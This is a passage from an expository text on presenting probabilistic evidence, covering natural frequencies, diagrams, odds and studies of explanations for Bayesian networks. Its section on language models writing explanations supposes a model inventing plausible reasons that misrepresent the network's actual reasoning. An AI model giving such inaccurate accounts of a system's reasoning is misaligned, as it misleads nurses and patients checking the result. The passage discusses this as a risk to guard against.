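Counts don't save these steps if each one refers to a different group of 100. The clinic could say that 1 in 100 people has the condition, that 80 in 100 ill people test positive, and that 10 in 100 healthy people do. These are relative frequencies. They restate the original percentages, so all five steps remain. Someone who adds them as if they were natural frequencies will get 80 out of 90, or 89%, which would be right if half the people at the clinic were ill. In Kopp's experiment with urns and cabs, relative frequencies didn't help.

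### How much natural frequencies help

The best-known evidence comes from *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995). One of its problems was about mammograms and used almost the same numbers as the clinic's test. *Base-rate respect* (Barbey and Sloman, 2007) reports that 16% of answers in the 1995 study were correct with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer later found a similar difference among 48 physicians, who solved 10% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts. They also spent about 25% longer on the problems with percentages.

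Leda Cosmides and John Tooby got even better results in 1996. Correct answers rose from 12% when the problem used percentages to 72% when it used counts. Other versions with counts reached 76% and, in the best condition, 92%. But their problem was easier, because everyone with the disease tested positive.

These early results were better than most that followed. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give the average success rates from Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of such experiments.

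| | Without a visual aid | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

Replacing percentages with counts (natural frequencies) multiplied the success rate by six when there was no visual aid, but by less than two when there was one. Adding a visual aid to the percentages helped about as much as replacing them with counts. These are averages over different experiments, so some of the differences may come from the participants or the problems.

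*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Natural frequencies helped less when both versions of a problem had a visual aid, and also when the problem gave only the two numbers needed for the answer. At the clinic, these would be the 0.8% of people who are ill and test positive and the 10.7% who test positive in all, so the reader would only have to divide the first by the second.

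Surprisingly, the advantage also shrank when a problem with counts asked for the answer as a count. Other research suggests that people do better when the question and the data use the same format, and *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that people took longer when the formats differed. Few studies had compared matching and mismatched questions directly, so relying on the meta-analysis's result would be risky.

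### Why three-quarters still fail

On average, 76% of people fail to solve Bayesian problems even with natural frequencies, although they only have to add two numbers and choose the right one to compare with the total. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked for the reason in people's written calculations. They gave 180 Bavarian students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and another in natural frequencies. The students could answer in either form.

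When the problem gave natural frequencies, 49% of the students converted them to probabilities and calculated with those. Only 18% converted percentages to natural frequencies when the problem gave percentages. The students' success depended far more on the format they used in their calculations than on the format they were given.

| Numbers in the problem | Numbers used to calculate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
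| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Percentages | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Percentages | 9% |

Students training to teach at academic secondary schools were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest, but were no more likely to use counts. This makes it less likely that counts only seemed to help because better students chose them. Weber and colleagues think students avoided counts out of habit, because German schools teach probability mainly with percentages and fractions, and people often stick to a method they know when an easier one is available. Some students may also have felt that counting people isn't proper mathematics.

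Habit can't be the whole explanation, because 39% of the students who received counts and used them still failed. Another difficulty is that the question is about a different group from the one in the data. The reader learns that 8 of the 10 ill people test positive, and must then see those 8 as part of the 107 who test positive. Johnson and Tubau, in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*, treat this change of group as a central difficulty. A reader who doesn't make this change will answer "8 of 10", which is the inversion error again. Natural frequencies make this error less common but don't prevent it.

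In Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu's test of 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Many of the patients and jurors who need the most help may therefore gain the least. Clearer wording may help these readers more. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewording a problem, without adding any pictures, raised success from about 5% to more than 40%.

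An expert system can avoid much of this difficulty by doing the addition itself. People in the experiments had to work out the 8 of 107, but a patient at the clinic can read it. She may be able to follow a finished calculation that she couldn't have done. But she may not notice when the 10 in 1,000 is wrong for her, a skill these experiments didn't measure.

### Evolved for counting, or helped by visible groups?

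Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about why natural frequencies help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind has an evolved mechanism that works on counts, because early humans met events one at a time and could keep count of them, but never met a statement such as "the probability is 1%". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the more modest claim that people have procedures for Bayesian reasoning that suit counts, just as a pocket calculator works with Arabic numerals but not Roman ones. They also stressed that counts make the arithmetic simpler.

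Barbey and Sloman argue instead that counts help because they show which groups lie inside which. For example, the 8 people who are ill and test positive are among the 10 who are ill, who are among the 1,000. On this view, people answer 80% when they judge quickly by association, but they can reason more slowly, using simple rules about groups, once they see which groups contain which. Anything that shows how the groups fit together should help, whether or not it uses counts.

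Several findings support the second view. Even with percentages, people do better when the question leads them to work out the smaller group and then the larger group that contains it. Miroslav Sirota and his colleagues also found no sign that realistic pictures of people help, although they should if the mind evolved to count individual things. In the stronger of two experiments, the data were 13 times as probable if realism made no difference as if it did.

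Differences between people also suggest that reasoning about counts is not automatic. An automatic mechanism should work about equally well for everyone, whatever their analytical ability. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, used this prediction to test the two accounts, and found that differences in how people think predict how well they reason. Other researchers found that a good working memory and a tendency to question one's first answer are associated with success even when the problem uses natural frequencies.

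Supporters of the first view can point to how widely the effect appears. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) stressed that physicians benefited in each of four diagnostic tasks. In a later study, most fourth-graders found the exact answer when natural frequencies came with rows of icons, as did most children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers. This shows that people can solve such problems without formal training in probability. But the icons also make the groups visible, so Barbey and Sloman would expect the same result.

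Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also replied that their critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general, and that their account had included the groups and the simpler arithmetic from the start. The psychologist Gary Brase, who also favours the evolutionary view, attributes differences between people to how well they can turn a problem into countable things. After these replies, most of the results fit either account. The evolutionary claim is the hardest part to test and the least necessary, because one addition is easier than five steps however the mind evolved.

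Neither account explains all the findings. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could move cards representing the information, whether it was given as single-event probabilities or natural frequencies. The benefit didn't come only from having all the groups laid out. Fenwick and colleagues prefer to ask how people learn to solve these problems, because a minority succeed with percentages and no help.

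A presenter can choose a format without settling the dispute, because both accounts support keeping everyone in one population and showing how it divides. Relative frequencies are a poor substitute under either account. Under the second, a presenter who has to use percentages should draw the groups.

### Trees, tables and icons

A tree starts with the whole population and divides it step by step.

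- 1,000 people tested
  - 10 ill
    - 8 test positive
    - 2 test negative
  - 990 healthy
    - 99 test positive
    - 891 test negative

A tree diagram shows the base rate first, where a checker can hardly miss it. But the 8 and the 99 are on different branches, so she still has to find and add them. A two-by-two table puts them in the same column, with their total below.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
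|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The table makes it easy to read off 8 of 107 for a positive test and 2 of 893 for a negative one. A reader can still mistakenly divide the 8 by the 10, which is in the same row. The base rate is also less prominent, because it is in the last column. A double tree keeps the base rate prominent and makes 8 of 107 easy to read off. It has a second, upside-down tree below the first, which combines the 8 and the 99 into the 107.

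Even when the answer is on the page, some readers will choose another number. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study of advanced medical students who used double trees and a related diagram with every number filled in. The students found the right answer 80% of the time with natural frequencies and 70 to 73% with probabilities. They didn't have to calculate anything, so the wrong answers must have come from picking the wrong number in the diagram. Highlighting the 8 and the 107 would be a sensible precaution.

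Counts aren't always better than probabilities inside a diagram. *How general is the natural frequency effect* asked about joint probabilities, such as the probability that someone is ill and also tests positive. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people did better with probabilities in three of the five formats tested, including two-by-two tables. A table of probabilities would show the clinic's answer, 0.8%, as a single entry, whereas a reader using a table of counts has to find both the 8 and the 1,000.

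An icon array shows each person as a small figure or dot, with different colours for the ill and the healthy. The results with children suggest that it suits readers who struggle with numerals, and simple dots should work as well as realistic figures. Icon arrays take up too much space when a disease is rare. Showing one case of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 requires 10,000 icons, which is more than readers will count.

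The meta-analysis averaged across different kinds of visual aid, so a designer can't use its 47% to choose between them. *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* (2015) found that people with visual aids also judged their own accuracy better. That could help in a courtroom, where lawyers and judges have misread likelihood ratios while rating their own understanding highly.

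### When there are many findings

Natural frequencies work best with one finding, but expert systems usually combine several. Each yes-or-no finding doubles the number of branches at the bottom of the tree. One finding gives 4 branches, ten give 2,048, and 20 give more than 2 million (2ⁿ⁺¹ for n findings).

A designer can keep only the two branches that match the patient's findings, but then the imagined population has to be larger. If the woman tests positive on a second, independent test with the same error rates, 80% of the 8 ill people and 10% of the 99 healthy ones remain, which is 6.4 and 9.9 people. To get whole numbers, the clinic has to start with 10,000 people.

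Odds avoid this problem. The clinic multiplies 1:99 by 8 for each positive result.

| Independent positive results | People needed for whole numbers | Natural frequency | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 of 107 | 8:99 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 64 of 163 | 64:99 | 39% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 512 of 611 | 512:99 | 84% |

Odds of 64:99 compare the 64 ill people with the 99 healthy people who have the same results, while "64 of 163" compares those 64 with everyone who has those results. Adding the two sides of the odds gives the total of 163, so a program can calculate with odds and print counts.

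Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, tested whether people do better with odds than with natural frequencies when there are two tests. In this crossover trial, 167 fifth-year medical students and 162 psychology students in Germany tried both formats in random order. The problem described a virus that infected 10 of 1,000 people.

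With natural frequencies, participants read that 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others test positive. With odds, they read that the chance of being infected was 10 to 990 and that a positive result increased it eightfold. They then calculated the answer after one positive test and after two.

| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
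| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Both differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted and registered in advance. Of the people who solved the first problem, 10% of those using natural frequencies also solved the second, compared with 41% of those using odds. In both formats, the most common mistake after two positive tests was to repeat the answer for one positive test.

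Odds worked best on the harder problem, but almost nine in ten participants still got it wrong. Many who used odds treated them as shares of the whole population. They multiplied the 10 by 8 correctly, then wrote "80 to 920" instead of "80 to 990" so that the two numbers would add up to 1,000. The trial accepted answers in odds, so participants didn't have to convert them to probabilities. To convert odds of 640 to 990, a reader has to divide 640 by the total, 1,630, which gives 39%. If she divides by 990 instead, she will get 65%.

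The comparison put natural frequencies at a disadvantage in one respect. To solve the second problem, participants had to turn "8 out of 10" into 80% and apply it again to the 8. Earlier studies involving several tests, including *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, gave people the counts they needed, and an expert system can do the same. The trial therefore shows which format is better for calculating by hand, but not which is better for reading a finished answer.

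Participants found natural frequencies easier to understand than odds (median ratings of 19 and −15 on a scale from −50 to 50). But they thought the same test was more accurate when it was described in odds (8 compared with −12), perhaps because "eightfold" sounds impressive. A presenter who uses a likelihood ratio should also print the resulting probability, because the ratio alone can make weak evidence look strong.

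Some of the difficulty with odds may come from unfamiliarity. The review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* found that likelihood ratios were the least well understood of the measures it covered, but suggested that professionals might not be used to them. In the German trial, participants who had met similar problems before did particularly well with natural frequencies but worse than the others with odds. This suggests that practice with one format can make another harder to use. About 10% of all participants solved the one-test problem only with odds, so showing both formats might help more people than showing either alone.

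Another weakness of odds in an expert system is that multiplying the usual likelihood ratios ignores any overlap between findings, whereas counts can include it. In the earlier example of a test and a scan that both give false alarms for cysts, 4 of the 8 ill people who test positive also have an abnormal scan, as do about 25 of the 99 healthy people who test positive. The reader can see that about 4 of the 29 people with both findings are ill, or 14%, without knowing anything about independence.

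### Which format for which output

Some of the following suggestions go beyond the experiments, which mostly tested whether people could calculate an answer. These suggestions assume that the system does the arithmetic and that the reader wants to check whether the result makes sense.

| What the system reports | Suitable format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A probability based on one finding | Natural frequencies, with the base rate and the total | "Of 1,000 people tested, 10 are ill. In all, 107 test positive, and 8 of them are ill." |
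| A probability based on many findings | A count of people with the same findings, beside the percentage | "Of 100 smokers with a positive X-ray and shortness of breath, about 24 have lung cancer (24%)." |
| The effect of one more finding | The probability before and after | "The second positive test raises the probability from 7.5% to 39%." |
| Evidence that readers will combine with their own starting odds | A likelihood ratio with a worked example | "Multiply your odds by 8. If they were 1 to 99, they become 8 to 99, or 7.5%." |
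| The probability that two things are both true | A percentage, in a two-by-two table if there is room | "0.8% of the people tested are ill and test positive." |
| A probability for a very rare condition | Counts from one large population, without icons | "Of 100,000 people tested, 10 are ill. In all, 1,010 test positive, and 8 of them are ill." |

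## Explaining how the system reached its conclusion

The lung-cancer network gives a probability of 24.4% for a smoker with a positive X-ray and shortness of breath, and 2.8% for a non-smoker with the same findings. Good formatting makes both figures easy to read, but a nurse surprised by the 2.8% also needs to know why it is so low. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programs that list what each finding contributed, trace its influence through the network, compare possible scenarios for the patient, or rank the arguments for a conclusion.

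### Listing what each finding contributed

The simplest explanation is a list of the findings with a score for each. A natural score is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because readers can then add the scores instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 doubles the odds, a weight of 2 quadruples them, and a weight of −1 halves them. The list for the non-smoker looks like this.

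| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (1.2%) | 0.012 | −6.4 |
| Positive X-ray | 4.5 | +2.2 |
| Short of breath | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| Non-smoker | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| Final odds (2.8%) | 0.028 | −5.1 |

The nurse can see that being a non-smoker cancelled nearly all the effect of the X-ray, and that the base rate counts for more than any of the findings. Suermondt and Cooper mention GLADYS, an early program for dyspepsia that explained its conclusion with a table of the findings for and against it.

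Showing only the rule that links a finding to a disease is less helpful. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, points out that MYCIN printed the strength of the rule it used, such as 0.8, but not how much the rule changed the degree of belief in the conclusion. This encourages users to mistake the 0.8 for the probability of the conclusion, which neglects the base rate.

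A finding doesn't change the probability by a fixed number of percentage points, although most readers would find percentage points more familiar than logarithms. A positive X-ray adds 4 points if it is the only finding, and 18 points if the patient is also known to be a breathless smoker. Its weight is 2.2 in both cases. The points for each finding may also not sum to the total change. For a breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, removing the X-ray lowers the probability by 18 points, removing the smoking by 14, and removing the breathlessness by 11. These sum to 43 points, although the three findings together raised the probability by only 23.

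Weights add up in any order only if the findings don't overlap. In the earlier example of a test and a scan that both give false alarms for cysts, the scan has a weight of 2.3 on its own but only 1.0 after a positive test. Printing 2.3 in both cases would exaggerate the evidence, so the program should print 1.0 after a positive test and explain why the weight is lower. Otherwise, the reader may conclude that the scan is a poor one.

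### Tracing the influence through the network

A list of weights doesn't show why a finding matters. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) looked for explanations that resemble how people already think, so they asked people to reason aloud about short problems. In one, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold or having an allergic reaction to a cat. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking in the next room.

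Most people easily worked out that the paw prints make a cold less likely and that the barking makes it more likely again. In the researchers' network for this problem, the probability of a cold is 52% given the sneezing, falls to about 27% with the paw prints added, and rises to 44% with the barking added. The effect of the barking can be explained in four steps.

1. The barking is evidence of a dog.
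2. A dog would explain the paw prints, so they are now weaker evidence of a cat.
3. If a cat is less likely, so is an allergy.
4. If an allergy is less likely, it explains the sneezing less well, so a cold is more likely.

A program can find the direction of the overall effect by giving each step a plus or a minus sign. Steps 2 and 4 are cases of explaining away, so they each get a minus. The two minuses cancel, so the barking raises the probability of a cold.

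A lay person can check each step against what she knows. If the paw prints were on top of a tall bookcase, she could object that a small dog can't have left them. But the steps don't show how large the effect is, and they would be the same if the barking had raised the probability only from 27% to 28%. The method as first described also worked only for yes-or-no variables, in networks with at most one route between any two of them.

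### Comparing possible stories

When people reasoned aloud, they more often used a different strategy. They imagined one or two complete stories that would account for the evidence and asked which was more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, can explain a conclusion in this way. When Harry has sneezed but hasn't yet seen the paw prints, its explanation contains the following stories.

| Story | Probability |
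|---|---|
| He has a cold. There is no cat, so he has no allergy. | 47% |
| Other, less likely stories in which he has a cold | 6% |
| He has no cold. A cat has caused an allergy. | 48% |

QIQ also explains why the two main stories are about equally likely. Before the sneezing, a cold was unlikely (8%), and so was a cat (10%). Each story needs one of these unlikely events, which a reader can see without multiplying anything.

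This method gives the exact answer if it includes every story, but each new yes-or-no variable can double the number of stories. QIQ therefore lists the most probable ones and groups the rest together. Leaving out the rest would be a mistake even in this small example, because the most probable story has no cold in it, while the total probability of a cold is 52%. Henrion and Druzdzel add that in medicine, it may be more important to list an unlikely story that ends in death than a more likely one with minor consequences.

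Stories suit courts because lawyers already argue by telling them. *A method for explaining Bayesian Networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to tell a judge or jury which stories a network contains, how well the evidence supports each one, and how good each is as a story. But a coherent story can seem more probable than it is, so the program should print each story's probability beside it.

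### Ranking the arguments

In a larger network, a finding may influence the conclusion by several routes. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds these routes, groups those that belong together, and presents the strongest first. In one example network, tuberculosis and lung cancer can both cause an abnormal X-ray. For a patient who has an abnormal X-ray but not tuberculosis, the explanation is roughly as follows.

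- The X-ray is abnormal, which makes it strongly more likely that the patient has tuberculosis or cancer.
- The patient doesn't have tuberculosis, which makes it strongly more likely that he has lung cancer.

The program treats these as one argument because the X-ray is stronger evidence of cancer once tuberculosis has been ruled out. It combines two arguments when multiplying their separate effects on the odds doesn't give their joint effect. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two switches are both on, and each is on half the time. The odds that the alarm is sounding are 1:3. Learning that one switch is on multiplies the odds by 3. Treating the two switches as separate arguments would multiply the odds by 9, giving 3:1, or 75%. But if both switches are on, the alarm is certainly sounding, so the program has to present the two facts together.

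Each argument's strength is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds, which is in effect the weight of evidence of a whole chain of reasoning. The program turns this number into a word, and anything above 1 counts as at least "strongly". If the logarithms are natural, a strength above 1 multiplies the odds by more than about 2.7. In the lung-cancer network, a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer from 1.2% to 5.0%, which the program would then describe as "strongly more likely".

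Many readers would probably take "strongly" to mean a bigger change in probability. *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (Elsaesser and Henrion, 1990) studied the phrases people use for such changes. Henrion and Druzdzel report that the phrases depended more on the difference between the two probabilities than on the ratio of the probabilities or odds. If so, people would describe a rise from 1% to 5% in the same way as a rise from 91% to 95%, although the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 2. Printing the probabilities before and after would prevent this misunderstanding.

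The arguments also only approximate the network's calculation. Sevilla and colleagues combined the arguments into a probability and compared it with the standard calculation on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The results differed by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, although both methods ranked cases in mostly the same order. The arguments tended to overstate the effect of the evidence. A reader who combined them correctly could therefore get a different probability from the one on her screen, even if the network's calculation was also correct.

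To see whether the explanations helped, the researchers showed them to 25 professional contacts in computing and engineering, then excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand why the probability had changed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the ranked arguments 4.1 and a plain statement of the probabilities before and after 3.2, but didn't find the arguments significantly easier to follow than the plain statement. When asked which explanations would work well together, they most often chose these two.

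### Early tests with users

Elsaesser had tested a simpler kind of explanation in the 1980s. He designed a program for officials who judge whether new chemicals cause cancer, and it explained the effect of a single test result in words. In one sample explanation, there is "not quite an even chance" that a chemical causes cancer, based on its structure, and a positive test makes it "highly probable" that it does.

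The sample contains an error that the words make hard to notice. In the program's table of terms, "not quite an even chance" means 37 to 45%, and "highly probable" means 82 to 90%. The explanation says that a positive test is "quite likely" for this class of chemical, which means 73 to 81%. But if at most 45% of such chemicals cause cancer and at least 73% test positive, then at most 45/73, or 62%, of those that test positive can cause cancer, which is too low to be "highly probable". The sample may have been only an illustration, but readers would be more likely to catch such a mistake in a real report if it gave the numbers.

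In the experiment, two groups of about 50 technical staff at MITRE, an American research organisation, answered seven problems like the one about the cabs. For each problem, they chose which of five ranges contained the correct probability. Only one group's problems included an explanation, just before the question. Most people in the other group neglected the base rate, and the group given the explanation chose the correct range more often.

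That doesn't prove the participants followed the reasoning. Elsaesser's sample explanations end by stating the final probability in words, so a participant could have picked the matching range without understanding how the program calculated it. Elsaesser accepted that the experiment tested understanding only indirectly. The participants were also unusual lay people, since they worked for a technical organisation.

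Suermondt and Cooper tested explanations on people who would use them. Their program, INSITE, highlights the findings that support or contradict a conclusion and the routes by which they affect it. The study used INSITE with ALARM, a network of 37 variables that helps anaesthetists interpret monitor readings during surgery. Thirteen residents and medical students assessed ten cases each, before and after seeing ALARM's probabilities. They had INSITE's explanations for half the cases, so 65 assessments were made with explanations and 65 without.

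| Change or opinion after using the program | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Considered ALARM's model too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

The last row is the most interesting for someone who wants to check a system, because it suggests that explanations helped users see what the network left out. It is also the weakest result, because a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, though the paper calls it significant. The statistical tests also treated the 65 assessments as independent, but they came from only 13 people.

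Because ALARM was right in every case, the researchers couldn't tell whether explanations would also make people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Later researchers compared four methods of explanation, which are used to answer different questions. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) described an unfinished survey of the methods, and *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) reported how well participants thought they understood each one.

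| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which stories fit the evidence, and how well? |
| Argument diagram | How does each finding lead to the conclusion? |
| Incremental explanation | Which findings matter most, and do they support the conclusion? |
| Most probable explanation | What is the likeliest combination of values for all the variables? |

Comparing the methods therefore takes more than asking which one people understand best. A nurse who suspects that the program has overlooked a symptom needs the incremental explanation, even if she finds a story easier to follow. Raphaela Butz, who led the survey, considers the bare list of most likely values uninformative for medical experts. In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), she adds arguments in ordinary language to explain the list.

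### What the public thought of the explanations

Babakov and colleagues tested ranked arguments on a much wider group of 124 people recruited online, all with at least a technical or community college education. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks, watched a video and took a five-question quiz.

After removing three people for poor or AI-written answers, the researchers reported quiz results for 121 people. Only 79 (65%) knew what a node stands for. Another 22 thought a node was the probability that a patient has lung cancer, and 16 thought it was an arrow. But 85% understood that an abnormal X-ray can change the probabilities of other variables even though no arrows lead out of the X-ray node. The researchers then excluded eight people who finished too quickly and 25 who got more than one question wrong, leaving 88.

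Each of these 88 participants saw one of two cases from a car-insurance network. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first rated this change on its own, then read and rated two arguments for it. According to one argument, the brakes suggested a mild accident and the medical costs a severe one, and on balance severe damage was slightly more likely.

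Most participants found the explanation clear and said that it increased their trust in the prediction. But most had already found the prediction clear before they read the explanation. Every participant saw an explanation, so there was no comparison group without one, and participants rated different statements before and after reading it. The paper says that explanations "significantly improved user understanding and trust", but it reports no statistical test of this.

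The participants didn't have to find an error, so their ratings of clarity and trust are only weak evidence of whether the explanation would have helped them find one. An explanation can be clear even when the conclusion it supports is wrong.

Their written comments are more encouraging. Some asked where the starting probabilities came from, and why the network gave "no damage" the highest probability when an accident would nearly always cause some damage. They had noticed the base rate and questioned it, which many people in the experiments on base-rate neglect failed to do. Others asked how much each fact had contributed, which a list of weights would have shown.

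Several participants also noticed that the text and the diagram seemed to conflict. In the text, an argument "weakly" raised the probability of severe damage, while the diagram showed a large increase. Both were correct, because the text described one argument and the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence. Babakov and colleagues suggest showing how the probability changes at each step.

### Testing understanding with questions

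In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025), Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues measured understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers. They recruited people in Britain online and taught them about Bayesian networks using a car battery example. Participants had to answer at least half the tutorial questions correctly to continue. Fifty-five failed, dropped out or ran out of time, and 124 continued.

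The researchers divided the 124 participants at random into four groups. One group saw only the network with its probabilities and a scale defining phrases such as "greatly increases". The other three also saw explanations, one in words, one in colours and animations, and one in both. Everyone answered 40 questions about two small networks with invented stories, so they could not rely on what they already knew.

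In one story, people who visit Podunk Beach or use Dunkalot Sunscreen may get a skin condition called Dermascare. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. The explanation divides this increase between two routes.

- People who use the sunscreen are more likely to have visited the beach, which greatly increases the probability of Dermascare (by 32 points).
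- The sunscreen itself slightly reduces the probability (by 4 points).

Using the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare because it is evidence of where the person has been. Without this explanation, a reader might think that the sunscreen causes Dermascare and mistakenly throw it away.

All three kinds of explanation helped people answer questions about how much and by which routes a finding contributes, and how other findings change its effect. They raised the average mark per question by 0.21 to 0.51, where a correct answer earned 1. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were than in the group without explanations.

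| Question | Words | Visuals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a finding contribute? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How do other findings change its effect? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| By which routes does it have an effect? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

An odds ratio of 13.5 would raise a 40% chance of answering correctly to 90%. Combining words and visuals was significantly better than visuals alone for questions about contributions, and better than words alone for questions about routes. The other differences between the three kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

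Part of the improvement may have come from participants copying phrases from the text rather than reasoning about it. Participants who read that a route "greatly increases" the probability could choose the same phrase from the list of answers. The visuals also helped, even though participants who had only visuals had to understand what the colours and animations meant before they could choose a phrase. These participants did nearly as well as those who had text.

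The explanations made no detectable difference when participants had to make a further inference themselves. One such question was what would happen to the probability of Dermascare if they also learned that someone had eaten Jumbo's Ice Cream. To answer it, participants had to combine a fact from the story, that the ice cream is sold mainly at the beach, with one from the explanation, that visiting the beach makes Dermascare more likely.

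Only three of the 40 questions were of this kind, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But any benefit was significantly smaller than the benefit for questions about routes. This matters because checking a conclusion often requires this kind of step, such as working out how a symptom nobody entered would change it.

### From small networks to real ones

These studies show that fairly well-prepared people can learn from an explanation how a small network reached its conclusion. Nyberg and colleagues' participants had passed a tutorial, and 109 of the 124 had a university degree. Babakov and colleagues analysed data only from people who had done well on their quiz. A hospital can't exclude patients for failing a quiz, and the people screened out may be the ones who most need an explanation.

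The design of Nyberg and colleagues' experiment also gave the explanations an advantage. Ordinary software for Bayesian networks lets users add or remove a finding and watch the probabilities change, but the version in the experiment didn't. With ordinary software, a user could see how much the sunscreen contributed by removing it and watching the probability fall by 28 points. The experiment therefore shows that explanations are better than a fixed picture of the network, but not that they are better than letting people change the findings themselves.

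The researchers wrote their explanations by hand, following templates they were still turning into software. They say their approach suits only small networks, because it describes every arrow on a route and works through each interaction between findings. Sevilla and colleagues' program generates explanations automatically, but the team recommends it for networks of about 20 variables because the calculations become slow on larger ones. Pathfinder has more than 130 features, so any explanation short enough to read would have to leave out most of its reasoning, and a mistake could be in the part left out.

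However, selecting the right arguments wouldn't reveal a missing arrow, such as the one from smoking to breathlessness in the lung-cancer network. An accurate explanation would be that smoking makes cancer more likely and breathlessness makes it more likely still. Both statements are true, but they leave out bronchitis. The nurse would have a better chance of spotting the problem if the explanation included the diagram and the question of what else could cause the breathlessness.

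### When a language model writes the explanation

Templates produce stiff sentences and don't adapt well to new networks, so designers may prefer to have a language model write the explanation. Nyberg and colleagues call this a natural next step, but warn that the model will need good training and that someone must check that its answers don't misrepresent the network's reasoning. They didn't test a model, so they can't say how often this would happen.

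A template can also be wrong, as Elsaesser's sample explanation shows, but its mistakes tend to follow a pattern that a designer can find and correct. A language model could make a different mistake for each patient. For example, it might write any of these sentences to explain the lung-cancer network's results.

- "The positive X-ray means a 90% chance of cancer." This is the inversion error, since 90% is the share of cancer patients whose X-ray is positive.
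- "The non-smoker's risk is low because her X-ray was only weak evidence." The X-ray more than quadrupled the odds. Her risk is low because cancer is rare, especially among non-smokers.
- "The program gave the smoker's breathlessness less weight because smokers often have bronchitis." This is sensible medicine, but the network did no such thing.

The last sentence is the most dangerous because it would reassure any reader who had noticed the missing link. The model would have described how a good program should reason, which would hide the fact that this program doesn't reason that way. More medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this mistake and might make it more likely.

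People tend to trust a language model's longer explanations more, so a reader may not be suspicious of a well-written paragraph. Designers can reduce the risk by having the Bayesian program calculate every number and the direction of every effect, and using the language model only to put them into sentences. Ordinary software can then compare the numbers in the text with those in the network. Invented reasons, such as the one about bronchitis, are harder to detect this way, so the explanation should include only sentences that describe an arrow in the diagram, and the program should show which arrow each sentence describes.

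The user can test some claims herself. If she reads that not smoking lowered the probability from 10.3% to 2.8%, she can remove that entry and see whether the probability returns to 10.3%.

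## Teaching people, and leading them through the calculation

A good display or explanation leaves the reader with less to work out. Someone could also teach her to do the calculation herself, or lead her through it one question at a time. Psychologists have tried both in laboratories, and an English defence team tried the second on two juries.

### Courses in Bayesian reasoning

Some early experiments relied on corrective feedback, in which people solved a problem, learned the right answer and went on to the next one. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reviewed earlier attempts to teach Bayesian reasoning and found little success. A reader who answers 80% and then learns that the right answer was 7.5% knows that she made a mistake, but not where she made it. The Californian students who judged projects had a similar problem, and their average answer was still far from correct after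 200 rounds of feedback.

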